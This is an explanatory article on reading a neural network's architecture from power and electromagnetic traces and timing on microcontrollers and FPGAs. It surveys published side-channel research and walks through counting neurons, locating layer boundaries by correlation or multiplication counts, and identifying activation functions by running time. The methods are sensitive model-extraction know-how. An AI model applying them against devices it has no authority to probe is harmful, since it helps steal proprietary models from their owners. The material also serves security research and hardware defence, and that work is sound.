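# Reading a neural network's architecture from power traces and timing on microcontrollers and FPGAs

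## What is simple power analysis, and why would anyone use it on a neural network?

Simple power analysis (SPA) is a method of finding out what a chip is computing from a recording of the power it draws. Cryptographers developed it in the 1990s to extract secret keys from smart cards. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun defined it in *Differential Power Analysis* as the direct interpretation of power measurements from a chip running a cipher. Since 2018, researchers have applied the same idea to neural networks, which manufacturers now build into cameras, wearables and drones that a customer can take home and open.

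An observer of such a device can often read the network's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, their types and sizes, and which functions it applies between them. The architecture does not include the weights, which are the thousands or millions of numbers set by training.

### The arithmetic inside a network

A neural network is a long run of simple arithmetic. Its unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds up the products together with one more number, the bias b, and passes the total through an activation function f:

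y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A small chip computes this sum one input at a time, multiplying each input by its weight and adding the product to a running total. Each such step is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, so a neuron with n inputs takes n MACs and then one activation.

The activation function makes the result nonlinear. Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The most common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and softmax turns the outputs of the last layer into probabilities for each class. All but ReLU involve exponentials, which take a small processor much more work than a comparison with zero.

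Neurons are arranged in layers. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. A network made only of such layers is a multilayer perceptron. A convolutional layer, the usual first stage for images, moves a small grid of weights called a kernel across the input and uses those same weights to compute a weighted sum at each position. A pooling layer shrinks the result. For example, max pooling can keep only the largest number in each two-by-two window.

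The type and size of a layer determine how many MACs the chip performs. For a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a fully connected layer of 200 neurons has 784 × 200 = 156,800 weights and needs one MAC for each. A convolutional layer with sixteen 5 by 5 kernels has only 400 weights, but the chip applies each kernel at 24 × 24 positions on the image, so the layer needs 24 × 24 × 25 × 16 = 230,400 MACs. These MACs take time and draw current in a repeating pattern that depends on the layer's dimensions.

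### Why the power draw follows the computation

A chip's transistors switch when charge flows onto or off their gates. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) explain in *Introduction to differential power analysis* that this flow consumes power and produces electromagnetic radiation, and that the chip's power draw at any moment is the sum over everything switching at that moment. The total therefore depends on both the operation and the data. A processor may use different circuits for an addition and for loading a register, and these circuits draw different amounts of power. Adding the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 may also flip more transistors than adding 01 and 00.

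The two effects differ greatly in size. A cipher's repeated rounds are visible in a plot of a smart card's power draw, but the value of a single bit is not. When Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 encryptions on a smart card and looked at the same instant in each, the reading averaged 116.9 units if a certain bit was 1 and 121.9 if it was 0, while individual readings had a standard deviation of about 10. A single reading therefore reveals very little about the bit, but thousands of readings are enough to determine it.

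A recording of this kind is called a trace. To record one, an experimenter puts a small resistor in the chip's supply or ground line, so that the chip's current passes through it. An oscilloscope samples the voltage across the resistor millions of times a second, and dividing that voltage by the resistance gives the current. In the original paper, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun suggested a resistor of about 50 ohms. At five million samples a second, a one-millisecond operation gives a trace of 5,000 points. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) recorded neural networks on microcontrollers using a 10-ohm resistor and an amplifier, at 250 million samples a second. The equipment is ordinary, and in 1999 a sampler good enough for simple cases already cost less than $400.

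The alternative is a near-field probe, a small antenna held close to the chip to pick up its electromagnetic emission. It needs no change to the circuit board. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) used such a probe in *CSI NN*, the first study to make network architectures the main target of such measurements, and cut open the chip's package to get a cleaner signal. They argue that better antennas would make the opening unnecessary, but they did not test this. The experimenter reads an electromagnetic trace in the same way as a power trace. Some authors call the electromagnetic version SEMA.

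### How one trace can hold a secret

The standard example comes from RSA, a public-key cipher. To decrypt a message, the chip raises it to a secret power, the private exponent, and keeps the remainder after division by a public number. A simple program reads the exponent's bits from left to right. For each bit, it squares its running result, and if the bit is 1, it also multiplies the result by the message. For the exponent 1011, the sequence of operations is square, multiply; square; square, multiply; square, multiply.

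On one device that Kocher and colleagues recorded, multiplications drew more power than squarings, so each 1 in the key appears in the trace as a low bump followed by a high one, and each 0 appears as a single low bump. Anyone who knows the algorithm can read the key from a single trace, without statistics.

In another of their examples, a smart card ran triple DES, an older cipher that applies DES three times in a row. The card's power trace contained three bursts, and a closer view of the first showed a pattern that repeated 16 times, once for each round of DES. An analyst who didn't know which cipher the card used could have identified it by counting the bursts and repetitions. Counting a network's layers from its trace works in a similar way.

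A neural network is harder to protect than RSA because its sequence of operations is itself the secret. In RSA the sequence reveals the secret key, and Kocher, Jaffe and Jun considered it fairly simple to prevent this by writing the program so that no secret decides which branch it takes. But a network with eight layers has to compute all eight, even if the programmer avoids such branches.

### SPA, timing analysis and correlation power analysis

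Simple power analysis (SPA) needs one or a few power traces with features large enough to see. It reveals the order, number and type of operations. Noise can hide these features fairly easily, but an experimenter who can repeat the same computation can average many recordings into one clean trace.

Timing analysis needs only durations. In its simplest form, the attacker measures how long the device takes to answer. A power trace also lets the attacker time individual steps, since it marks where each one begins and ends. In one pair of traces from Kocher and colleagues, two runs of the same command diverge at a branch that took 20 clock cycles in one run and 41 in the other. They also show two runs of a function that took equally long but had peaks of plainly different heights, a difference that timing alone would miss. Work on neural networks usually combines the methods, using the shape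 of the trace to find a step and its duration to help identify it.

Correlation power analysis (CPA) is a statistical method used on neural networks mainly to recover weights. Suppose the attacker knows an input x and wants the weight w that the chip multiplies it by. For every candidate value of w, the attacker computes the product and predicts the power draw from it, typically by counting the 1 bits. After repeating this for many inputs, the attacker checks which candidate's predictions correlate best with the recorded traces. The method works on differences far too small to see, but it needs known and varied inputs, many traces and a reasonable model of how the chip leaks. The attacker must also know which multiplication to predict, which depends on the architecture.

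The number of traces needed for CPA and related attacks varies widely. *Guess My Weight* (2026) reports recovering a single weight with a few hundred traces after profiling, which means taking measurements with known values to give the attacker patterns to compare against. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who sees the leakage with no noise at all. This attacker needed fewer than ten traces to obtain a key of AES, the standard modern cipher, but could need more than 150,000 to get the exact weights of even a simple network. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million. These figures come from simulations of 16-bit floating-point arithmetic and do not carry over directly to every microcontroller. Still, they fit the pattern that Qaiss and colleagues find in earlier work, where attackers have read architectures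 from many kinds of chip but have mostly recovered only a few weights in the first layers.

### Microcontrollers and FPGAs

How much a power trace reveals depends on the chip. A microcontroller is a small, complete computer whose processor works through one stream of instructions. It performs the multiplications one after another and then the activation function, so the trace is close to a list of operations in the order they ran. Maji and colleagues could see separate peaks for multiplications, additions and ReLU. Most published work uses either the 8-bit AVR chips familiar from Arduino boards or Arm's 32-bit Cortex-M processors, which are common in wearables.

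A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a grid of logic blocks and wiring that a designer configures into a circuit, instead of a processor running a fixed program. The circuit can contain dozens of multipliers working in the same clock cycle. Their currents add up, so no single MAC stands out. In their survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, Méndez Real and Salvador (2021) caution that methods relying on the timing of individual operations may fail on parallel hardware for this reason. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) notes that counting layers by their repetitions also gets harder there. Coarse structure can still remain visible. When Kocher and colleagues recorded an FPGA encrypting data with AES, they could clearly see the separate encryptions and their rounds.

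An FPGA complicates this further because the designer decides how much of the network runs in parallel. Two circuits for the same network can produce quite different traces, so an observer has to separate the effects of the network from those of the circuit's layout. Partly for such reasons, *SoK*, by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, describes the existing attacks as highly dependent on the platform, and a successful attack on a Cortex-M chip is weak evidence that a similar one would work on an FPGA.

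### What the attacker has and knows

Someone with physical access to a device could in principle skip power analysis and copy the program from its memory. Researchers therefore usually assume that the manufacturer has blocked memory readout and closed JTAG, the port that engineers use for debugging.

Batina and colleagues imagine a person who has legally acquired a device and knows that it runs a neural network, but not which one. This person can feed it inputs, see its outputs and record its emissions, but does not tamper with the computation and cannot see the values passed between layers. The device has no protection against side channels. Méndez Real and Salvador call this a black-box setting and treat it as the standard assumption for reverse engineering. Knowing the inputs matters mostly for recovering weights, since an observer can count layers whatever input the network is processing.

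Laboratory conditions make the attack easier than this description suggests. Maji and colleagues kept peripherals, such as serial interfaces and data converters, inactive while the network ran, and they used a trigger signal to mark the start and end of the computation. They argue that a real device would acquire its data before running the network, so its peripherals would mostly be inactive during the computation. That is plausible for a fitness tracker that works in batches, but less so for a product that keeps its radio running throughout.

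FPGAs also allow attacks by someone who never touches the device. Data centres and some embedded systems let several users share one FPGA, and a malicious user can place a circuit next to the victim's that senses changes in the shared supply voltage. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this attack in which the attacker sees neither inputs nor outputs, and a processor on the same chip runs Linux and adds noise. This attacker needs less access than one with a probe but more preparation, and knows beforehand which software framework generated the victim's circuit, which settings that framework offers, and what the traces of each setting look like.

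### Why the architecture is worth having

The architecture is useful to an attacker first as a step towards the weights. In the survey by Méndez Real and Salvador, most attacks that target only the weights require the attacker to know the architecture already. Maji and colleagues, for example, assume that someone has already found the number of layers and neurons by methods like those of Batina and colleagues. The survey also lists attacks that recover a user's private input, such as an image, and these generally require knowing both the architecture and the weights.

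An attacker can also train a substitute network to imitate the original's outputs, without recovering its weights. Batina and colleagues point out that this is difficult for someone who does not know whether to build a perceptron or a convolutional network, how many layers to give it and which activation functions to use, especially if the number of queries has to stay low. The attacker can get this information from the trace before training begins. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes an attack in which the attackers first read the architecture of a network on an FPGA from its electromagnetic traces and then applied an ordinary model-extraction technique. Even an inexact substitute can serve as a cheap copy of a product or be used to test inputs meant to fool the original.

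Sometimes the network's design is itself valuable. Batina and colleagues give the example of laboratories that use neural networks to test the security of payment cards and keep the details confidential. A rival who learned a network's layout would avoid much of the trial and error that went into designing it.

This value is smaller when the architecture is not much of a secret. Many products adapt a published network such as AlexNet or ResNet, and some attacks take advantage of that. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, Xiang and colleagues assumed that a device was running one of a list of well-known networks and only tried to identify which one. The architecture of such a product is one of a few known options, so most of what its owner has to protect is in the weights. SPA can reveal the most about networks designed for a particular task, which on a small microcontroller may have only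 a handful of layers.

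## How are neurons and layers counted on a microcontroller?

A small network usually reaches a microcontroller as a C program, and the plainest such program is a set of nested loops. Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023), in *BlackJack*, a paper on protecting networks in small devices, write a fully connected layer as two loops: one over the layer's neurons and, inside it, one over each neuron's weights. A third loop around these covers the layers, so that the whole network looks roughly like this:

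```
for each layer l = 1 ... L
    for each neuron j = 1 ... n(l)
        sum = bias(l, j)
        for each input i = 1 ... n(l-1)
            sum = sum + weight(l, j, i) * in(i)
        out(j) = activation(sum)
    in = out
```

Here n(l) is the number of neurons in layer l, and n(0) is the number of inputs to the network. The processor finishes one neuron before it starts the next. A neuron in layer l therefore costs n(l−1) multiplications and one activation. If a multiplication takes a time t_mul, including the addition and the loop's own bookkeeping, and an activation takes t_act, the layer lasts about

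T(l) ≈ n(l) × (n(l−1) × t_mul + t_act)

Both times are averages. Maji and colleagues timed floating-point multiplications on the ATmega328P, the 8-bit AVR chip in the Arduino Uno, and found that the number of clock cycles depends on the two numbers' mantissas (significant digits) but not on their exponents. ReLU took longer for negative numbers than for positive ones. These differences change the length of a block in the trace but not the number of multiplications in it.

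The width of each hidden layer therefore appears in the trace twice, as the number of neurons in that layer and as the number of multiplications in each neuron of the next layer.

### The measurements in CSI NN

Batina and colleagues developed their method on the ATmega328P because it gives clean measurements. They trained each network on another computer, wrote it in C and compiled it for the chip. They recorded the chip's electromagnetic emission with a near-field probe over the opened package, while the chip signalled the start and end of each computation.

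The experiment used three multilayer perceptrons. One had a single hidden layer of 6 neurons, another had hidden layers of 6 and 5, and the deepest had 6, 5 and 5. The trace of the smallest network shows six consecutive blocks, each a stretch of multiplications followed by a sigmoid. The two operations look so different that a reader can count the neurons by eye, and the deeper networks produce similar traces. The multiplications are long enough to see partly because the ATmega328P has no floating-point hardware. The compiled code printed in the paper calls a separate routine for each multiplication.

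Batina and colleagues then ran the same 6-5-5 network on an Arduino Due, which has a 32-bit Cortex-M3 running at 84 MHz. This chip overlaps the stages of successive instructions and gives a noisier signal. They first ran AES encryption on it to find a good position for the probe. All the neurons were again visible.

The larger example on the Cortex-M3 had four hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons, with ReLU between layers and softmax at the output. A close view of one neuron shows 20 multiplications followed by a ReLU, and the full trace contains 50 such patterns. These patterns must come from the fourth hidden layer, the only one with 50 neurons that each perform 20 multiplications. The caption assigns them to the third hidden layer, but by the loop above, that layer has 20 neurons that each perform 30 multiplications.

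The paper's other figures give a rough duration for each multiplication. The network takes 50 input values and has 9 output classes, so the loop performs 2,500 + 1,500 + 600 + 1,000 + 450 = 6,050 multiplications. One run took 9.8 milliseconds on average, or about 1.6 microseconds (136 clock cycles) per multiplication, including its share of the run's other work. Batina and colleagues recorded 500 million samples a second, so each multiplication covers about 800 points of the trace.

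A later experiment on a different chip gave similar results. Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues (2025), in *Make Shuffling Great Again*, ran a perceptron with 7 inputs and layers of 5, 4 and 3 neurons on a Cortex-M4 and measured the chip's supply current through a resistor, without a probe. The five neurons of the first hidden layer are clearly separate in their trace, and so are the seven multiplications within one neuron, even when the program shuffles their order. The first multiplication runs from sample 490 to sample 1010, or 130 clock cycles at four samples per cycle, which is close to the average for the network on the Cortex-M3.

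### Why the layer boundaries are harder to see

Batina and colleagues could count neurons by eye, but they were much less sure where one layer ended and the next began. The pattern in the trace depends only on the multiplications and the activation function, and most layers contain both. Minor features at the boundaries let them place the boundaries only with "low confidence". These features are probably small because the loop does little between the last neuron of one layer and the first neuron of the next except switch to a new set of inputs and weights.

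Some later accounts omit this caution. Puškáč and colleagues say the earlier work found both neurons and layers by visual inspection, but it found only the neurons that way.

Ganesan and colleagues write that one layer of six neurons is impossible to tell apart from two layers of three. This is true if the trace shows only whole neurons, or at any resolution if the network has exactly three inputs. With four inputs, an observer who can count multiplications can tell them apart, because the single layer has six neurons with 4 multiplications each, while the two layers have three neurons with 4 multiplications each, followed by three with 3.

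Comparing how long each neuron takes to compute is less reliable. In the 6-5-5 network, a neuron in the second hidden layer performs 6 multiplications and one in the third performs 5. The sigmoid's running time on the ATmega328P varied with its input by up to 70 microseconds, which could easily hide the time taken by one extra multiplication in a single recording.

### Testing a boundary by correlation

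Batina and colleagues used correlation power analysis to determine where one layer ends and the next begins, by identifying which numbers each neuron multiplies. A neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the network's inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, while one in the second hidden layer multiplies the first layer's outputs.

Suppose the attacker has already assigned neurons 1 to n−1 to the first hidden layer and recovered their weights. Neuron n might still belong to that layer, or it might open the next one. The attacker tries to recover its weights under both assumptions:

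- If neuron n is still in the first hidden layer, its inputs are x₁ to x_n(0), which the attacker chose and therefore knows.
- If it opens the second hidden layer, its inputs are y₁ to y_(n−1), the outputs of the neurons before it, which the attacker can calculate from the weights recovered so far.

(The paper prints the upper limit of the second list as n−i, evidently a misprint for n−1.)

Under each assumption, the attacker runs the correlation analysis on the neuron's weights and records the highest absolute correlation among the candidates. If the assumed inputs are wrong, the predicted products differ from those the chip computed, so even the best candidate should correlate poorly. The attacker therefore accepts the assumption that gives the higher correlation. If that is the assumption that the inputs are the y values, the boundary lies just before neuron n.

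The attacker then calculates the completed layer's outputs and uses them as the known inputs for the next layer. This calculation also requires the activation function, so in practice the attacker carries out every part of the recovery on one layer before moving to the next.

Testing both assumptions doubles the number of correlations but needs no new recordings, since the same traces can be used for every neuron. The amount of computation depends mostly on how precisely the attacker wants to recover each weight. A full 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and shortening it to 16 bits, as Batina and colleagues suggest, leaves 65,536. Finding the layer boundary could in principle take even less computation, because a few of a neuron's multiplications could be enough to determine which inputs it takes.

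The test needs many more traces than counting neurons does. Batina and colleagues used 1,000 traces, each with a known input, for their weight experiments on the ATmega328P, and they report needing twice as many measurements on the Cortex-M3.

Ganesan and colleagues describe a shorter form of the test. The attacker runs the weight recovery on all the neurons as if each took the network's own inputs, and the last neuron with a strong correlation marks the end of the first hidden layer. They also repeated the weight recovery on a Cortex-M0+, on a network with 32 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 5 outputs, and recovered every weight correctly from 100 power traces. They attribute this better result to using fixed-point numbers, which are simpler than floating-point numbers, and power traces, which are less noisy than electromagnetic traces. The experiment supports the weight recovery step that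 the boundary test relies on, but they don't report using it to find a boundary.

The evidence is weaker for deep layers. Batina and colleagues say that the same procedure worked on the 50-30-20-50 network and on a handwritten-digit classifier with four hidden layers of 200 neurons. They support this with the accuracy of the reconstructed networks, which was 60.87% for the first (60.9% for the original) and 98.15% for the second (98.16% for the original), but they give no correlation values for the boundary test.

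Qaiss and colleagues, a group that includes Batina, later listed *CSI NN* among the attacks that recovered only a small number of weights from shallow layers of small models. That description is hard to reconcile with a full recovery of four hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Their simulations also give two reasons to expect recovery to be harder in deeper layers. A wrong weight makes every prediction that builds on it wrong, and the values inside a trained network tend to vary less between inputs in deeper layers, while correlation needs variation. In nearly every layer, the values varied even less with random inputs, which *CSI NN* used, than with real images.

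The boundary test requires less than the attacks in these simulations because it only needs a better correlation for the right inputs than for the wrong ones, not the exact weight. But it should be most reliable at the first boundary, where the inputs are known exactly, and less reliable with each later layer.

### Reading the boundaries from the multiplications

The loop offers another way to find the boundaries, which needs no statistics as long as the individual multiplications are visible. The example here is arithmetic from the loop and not a measurement. It takes a network with 4 inputs, hidden layers of 6, 5 and 5 neurons, and 3 outputs:

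| Layer | Neurons | Multiplications in each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 6 | 4 |
| Second hidden layer | 5 | 6 |
| Third hidden layer | 5 | 5 |
| Output layer | 3 | 5 |

An observer sees only 19 neurons in a row, with no layer names. The first 6 neurons have 4 multiplications each, the next 5 have 6 each, and the last 8 have 5 each.

The observer knows that the network has 4 inputs, which fits the first run of neurons. The seventh neuron performs 6 multiplications, so the layer before it must have 6 neurons, which matches the number in the first run. The twelfth neuron performs 5 multiplications, so the layer before it has 5 neurons, which also matches the count.

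No neurons follow the last 8, so their grouping can't be checked against a later layer. They could be a single output layer of 8 or a hidden layer of 5 followed by 3 outputs, since a layer of 5 also gives each neuron after it 5 multiplications. No other split works. For example, a hidden layer of 4 followed by 4 outputs would give the final 4 neurons only 4 multiplications each.

An observer who can see the network's three output values can tell that the output layer has 3 neurons and the hidden layer has 5. If the device reports only the winning class, the observer may have to feed it many inputs to learn how many classes there are. A different activation function on the output layer would also reveal the boundary between the two layers.

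Two neighbouring layers can also merge into one run earlier in the network, but there the boundary can be found from the number of multiplications in the neurons that follow. With 4 inputs and hidden layers of 4 and 6 neurons, the trace begins with ten neurons of 4 multiplications each. If the eleventh neuron performs 6 multiplications, the last six of those ten neurons form one layer and the first four form the layer before it. In general, when a run of neurons with m multiplications each is followed by neurons with a different number m′, the last layer in the run has m′ neurons, and any earlier layers in it have m neurons each.

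Only the layer sizes at the end of the network remain ambiguous, and layers of equal width increase the number of possibilities. For the digit classifier with 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 200 neurons and 10 outputs, the trace would contain 200 neurons with 784 multiplications each, followed by 610 neurons with 200 each. Those 610 neurons could be one layer, or layers of 200 and 410, or of 200, 200 and 210, or of 200, 200, 200 and 10. Only the last option fits a classifier with ten output classes.

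This method needs far fewer traces than the correlation test and can be used without knowing the weights or input values. It also does not get harder with depth, because an error in one layer does not affect the measurement of the next.

### What the count depends on

Counting this way works only if each multiplication can be distinguished in the trace. Every neuron in a layer performs the same number of multiplications, so an observer can count that number 50 times in a layer of 50 neurons, which helps catch mistakes. The number must also match the number of neurons in the previous layer.

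If the multiplications blur together but the neurons stay separate, the time each neuron takes may still show where the layers change. In the example above, a neuron takes 4 × t_mul + t_act in the first hidden layer, 6 × t_mul + t_act in the second and 5 × t_mul + t_act in later layers. The time per neuron should therefore increase by two multiplications at the first boundary and decrease by one at the next. An observer would have to average over many inputs to even out the variation in t_mul and t_act. This should work better with ReLU, which is short, than with a sigmoid.

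Optimised code is a more serious obstacle. A compiler or code generator can unroll a loop, writing out its body many times so that the processor checks the loop's condition less often. *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (2020) describes a tool that can unroll every loop in a network, or all but the outermost. The processor still performs the same multiplications, so unrolling alone does not change how many there are to count. But it removes the regular check and jump between multiplications, which may be part of what makes them easy to separate.

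The same tool can also generate vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, and these do change the count. *CMSIS-NN* (Lai, Suda and Chandra, 2018) describes how Arm's library of network routines uses them on Cortex-M processors. One instruction performs two multiply-accumulates, and the routine for a fully connected layer processes two or four neurons at the same time. In the four-neuron version, each pass through the inner loop performs eight multiply-accumulates. A layer of 200 neurons would then appear as 50 blocks, and an observer who did not know about the grouping would count only 50 neurons.

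The operations also become much shorter. In a test network of Lai and colleagues, a fully connected layer with 10,240 weights took about 0.1 milliseconds on a Cortex-M7 at 216 MHz. Since that time is rounded, each weight took between one and three clock cycles, compared with about 136 in the floating-point perceptron on the Cortex-M3. Telling single multiplications apart is much harder at that speed. The neuron counts in *CSI NN* come from the slower code, although Batina and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network built with CMSIS-NN.

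The library applies ReLU in a separate routine, which handles several values at once, instead of after every neuron. In a perceptron built this way, the activation no longer marks the end of each neuron, but it should appear as one short block at the end of each layer. Layers could then be easier to count than neurons, the reverse of what Batina and colleagues found with plain loops.

Interrupts from a timer or radio also complicate the count, because the processor stops in the middle of a neuron, runs other code and then returns. A single trace then contains a section that belongs to no layer, and every later operation is delayed. An observer without the quiet laboratory conditions of Maji and colleagues could record the same computation several times and look for the parts that stay the same, since an interrupt from an unrelated source would tend to fall in a different place each time.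 The observer would need to align the traces before averaging them, because the delays would otherwise blur the pattern.

A trace can also be too long to record at once. The 50-30-20-50 network ran for 9.8 milliseconds and produced about 4.6 million samples, which Batina and colleagues found too many to capture easily at a useful resolution. They instead recorded two neighbouring layers at a time, because a recording of a single layer contains no boundary between layers. They also averaged ten runs for each trace, so each trace took just over a second, and realigned the traces for every neuron they attacked. They note that a better oscilloscope would make splitting the recording unnecessary.

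Their digit classifier needs 278,800 multiplications, about 46 times as many. At the same speed and sampling rate, one run would last nearly half a second and produce more than 200 million samples. Someone who only wants to count could sample more slowly, as long as the peaks remain recognisable. Ten million samples a second would still give about 16 samples per multiplication and about 4.5 million for the whole run.

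## How does running time give away the activation function?

On a microcontroller that runs plain loops, each neuron appears in the trace as a series of multiplications followed by its activation function. The next neuron's first multiplication marks the end of the activation, so an observer can measure how long the activation took. This often identifies the function, because common activation functions require very different amounts of computation.

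ReLU needs only a comparison with zero. Sigmoid needs an exponential, e⁻ᵃ, where a is the neuron's weighted sum including the bias, then an addition and a division. Tanh needs slightly more, since it is a stretched and shifted sigmoid: tanh(a) = 2/(1 + e⁻²ᵃ) − 1. Softmax divides the exponential of each output by the sum of the exponentials of all outputs, so a layer with ten outputs needs ten exponentials.

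Exponentials are slow because small processors generally have no instruction for them. A maths library approximates the result with a series of multiplications and additions. Many microcontrollers, including the ATmega328P, also lack a floating-point unit, the circuit that handles numbers with a fractional part, so they have to do each multiplication and addition in software.

### Why the time also depends on the input

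The same function can take longer for one input than for another. A common cause is a branch, a point where the program chooses between two sequences of instructions. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, give the example of ReLU, which a conventional program computes by comparing the input with zero and then either assigning zero or leaving the value alone. These two paths may contain different instructions. The time the jump takes can also vary, because the processor fetches instructions from flash memory in advance and may have fetched the wrong ones.

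Library functions contain more branches than this. For large inputs, tanh is so close to 1 that a routine can skip the calculation and return 1. Other routines divide the input range into intervals and use a different formula in each.

Software arithmetic also makes the running time vary. Maji and colleagues give the example of a routine on the ATmega328P that converts an 8-bit integer to a floating-point number. It divides the integer by 128 and then doubles the result until it is at least 1, counting the doublings to find the exponent. The integer 200 needs no doublings, 100 needs one and 1 needs seven, so the running time reveals the size of the number to within a factor of two. Software division can also vary in running time. The routine they studied computes the answer one bit at a time and subtracts only if that bit is 1.

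### The timings in CSI NN

Batina and colleagues measured these effects on the ATmega328P with the same near-field probe that they used to count neurons. They recorded 2,000 traces for each activation function while the network processed random inputs between −2 and 2, and read the duration of the activation from each trace. The times are in nanoseconds:

| Activation function | Mean | Fastest run | Slowest run |
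|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5,975 | 5,879 | 6,069 |
| Sigmoid | 189,144 | 152,155 | 222,102 |
| Tanh | 184,864 | 51,909 | 210,663 |
| Softmax | 813,712 | 724,366 | 877,194 |

A single measurement is enough to recognise ReLU. Its slowest run took about 6 microseconds, while the fastest run of any other function took 52. Softmax is also well separated from the rest in this table, but its time depends on the number of outputs, so another network's softmax may not take about 800 microseconds.

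Sigmoid and tanh are much harder to tell apart. Any time between 152 and 211 microseconds could come from either, and their means differ by only 4.3 microseconds, or about 2%, so distinguishing them would require averaging many runs. The table gives no standard deviations, but if individual times had a standard deviation of 20 microseconds, the average of 100 runs would still be uncertain by 2 microseconds, nearly half the difference between the means.

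The shortest and longest running times are more useful than the mean times for identifying the activation function. Within the input range that Batina and colleagues tested, a run shorter than 152 microseconds can't be a sigmoid, and a run longer than 211 microseconds can't be tanh. An observer therefore needs to try several inputs until one gives a time that only one of the functions can produce. Plotting time against input also helps, because the pattern for tanh is more symmetric between positive and negative inputs.

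This last method has a practical difficulty, which Takatoi, Sugawara and colleagues (2020) point out in *Simple Electromagnetic Analysis Against Activation Functions of Deep Neural Networks*. The activation function's input is the neuron's total a, but the attacker controls only the network's inputs and needs the weights and bias to calculate a. Takatoi and colleagues conclude that the timing attack is impossible without those values, which seems too strong. The attacker can look for unusually short times without knowing a, or first recover the layer's weights by correlation and then calculate a for every trace.

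Still, a neuron's weights limit which activation times the attacker can observe. If the neuron's totals always fall within a narrow range, its times will cover only part of the range in the table, and the fastest runs of tanh may never occur. Recording several neurons in the same layer would help, since they usually share an activation function but have different weights.

### How the timings depend on the library and the chip

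Batina and colleagues did not explain why tanh and sigmoid have different timing patterns. To find the cause, Takatoi and colleagues repeated the measurement in Tinkercad, an Arduino Uno simulator, averaging ten runs for each input. They got the same two patterns with the standard C++ library. When they replaced the library's tanh with a version calculated from the exponential function, its timing pattern nearly matched the sigmoid's.

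The difference between the two patterns therefore comes from the library's tanh routine, which does not simply call the exponential function. The sigmoid takes a little longer when a is negative because it calculates e⁻ᵃ, and the exponential is slightly slower for positive numbers. These results come from a simulator, but they are a good reason not to treat the times in *CSI NN* as properties of the mathematical functions. An attacker who uses timing should first measure the library that the device is likely to contain, and Batina and colleagues recommend this kind of profiling for better precision.

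Measurements on real chips support this. Takatoi and colleagues also timed the four functions on an actual Arduino Uno, which contains the same ATmega328P. Tyvodar and colleagues timed three of them on a Cortex-M4 running at 84 MHz with its floating-point unit switched on. They tested inputs from −8 to 8 in steps of 0.01, ran each input five times and counted clock cycles with a counter inside the chip. ReLU took about 12 cycles, sigmoid 221 and tanh 403. The table compares all three sets of measurements in microseconds:

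| Activation function | ATmega328P, Batina and colleagues (mean) | ATmega328P, Takatoi and colleagues | Cortex-M4, Tyvodar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.98 | 13.76 | 0.143 |
| Sigmoid | 189.14 | 190.79 | 2.63 |
| Tanh | 184.86 | 204.35 | 4.80 |
| Softmax | 813.71 | 695.52 | – |

ReLU is by far the fastest function in every column, so an observer can recognise it on either chip without knowing exact times. The other comparisons are less stable. Tanh takes nearly twice as long as sigmoid on the Cortex-M4, but was slightly faster on average in *CSI NN*. Even on the same model of chip, ReLU took more than twice as long for Takatoi and colleagues as for Batina and colleagues. Differences in the compiled code or in where each group marked the start and end of the operation could explain this.

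A floating-point unit makes the functions much faster, but their running times still differ enough to tell them apart. On the 16 MHz Arduino Uno, sigmoid took about 3,050 clock cycles, roughly 14 times as many as on the Cortex-M4. On the Cortex-M4, sigmoid still takes over 200 cycles more than ReLU. An oscilloscope taking 500 million samples a second, the rate Takatoi and colleagues used, would record about 70 samples during a ReLU and 1,300 during a sigmoid. Tyvodar and colleagues used an internal counter and disabled interrupts, but an outside observer would have to find the start and end of each operation in a noisy trace.

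The Cortex-M4 measurements also show that part of the leak can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. The running times of sigmoid and tanh still varied with the input, mostly in the middle of the range, but ReLU stayed close to 12 cycles throughout. The compiler had translated ReLU into a comparison and a conditional move, an instruction that replaces the value only if the comparison is true. The processor runs the same instructions for positive and negative inputs, so the running time no longer reveals the input's sign.

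### Telling functions apart by the shape of the trace

Because timing patterns depend so much on the library, Takatoi and colleagues tried to recognise the operations inside the activation function instead. They trained small perceptrons, each with a different activation function, to compute the exclusive-or of three inputs, and ran them on the Arduino Uno. They recorded the opened chip's electromagnetic emission while it computed the first neuron of the first hidden layer.

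The recordings were too noisy to read, even after the oscilloscope averaged 400 of them. Takatoi and colleagues therefore took the upper envelope of the averaged trace, a curve that runs along the tops of its peaks, and smoothed it with a moving average. In the processed traces, the multiplications look clearly different from the activation that follows them.

ReLU is short and has no exponential pattern. In the softmax network, the first hidden layer had three neurons, and its trace contains nine multiplications followed by three repetitions of the exponential pattern. Counting the repetitions gives the number of softmax inputs, so on an ordinary classifier it could also reveal the number of classes. That would help resolve the ambiguity left at the end of a network when an observer counts only neurons and multiplications.

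Sigmoid and tanh took similar times in this experiment, 191 and 204 microseconds, but tanh had two extra groups of peaks, one directly after the neuron's multiplications and the other in the second half of the activation. Takatoi and colleagues attribute them to the extra multiplication and subtraction in the formula for tanh. This explanation is uncertain because they also say they used the library's tanh function, which may not follow that formula. The peaks could still identify tanh on this chip whatever their cause, but a different library might produce different peaks.

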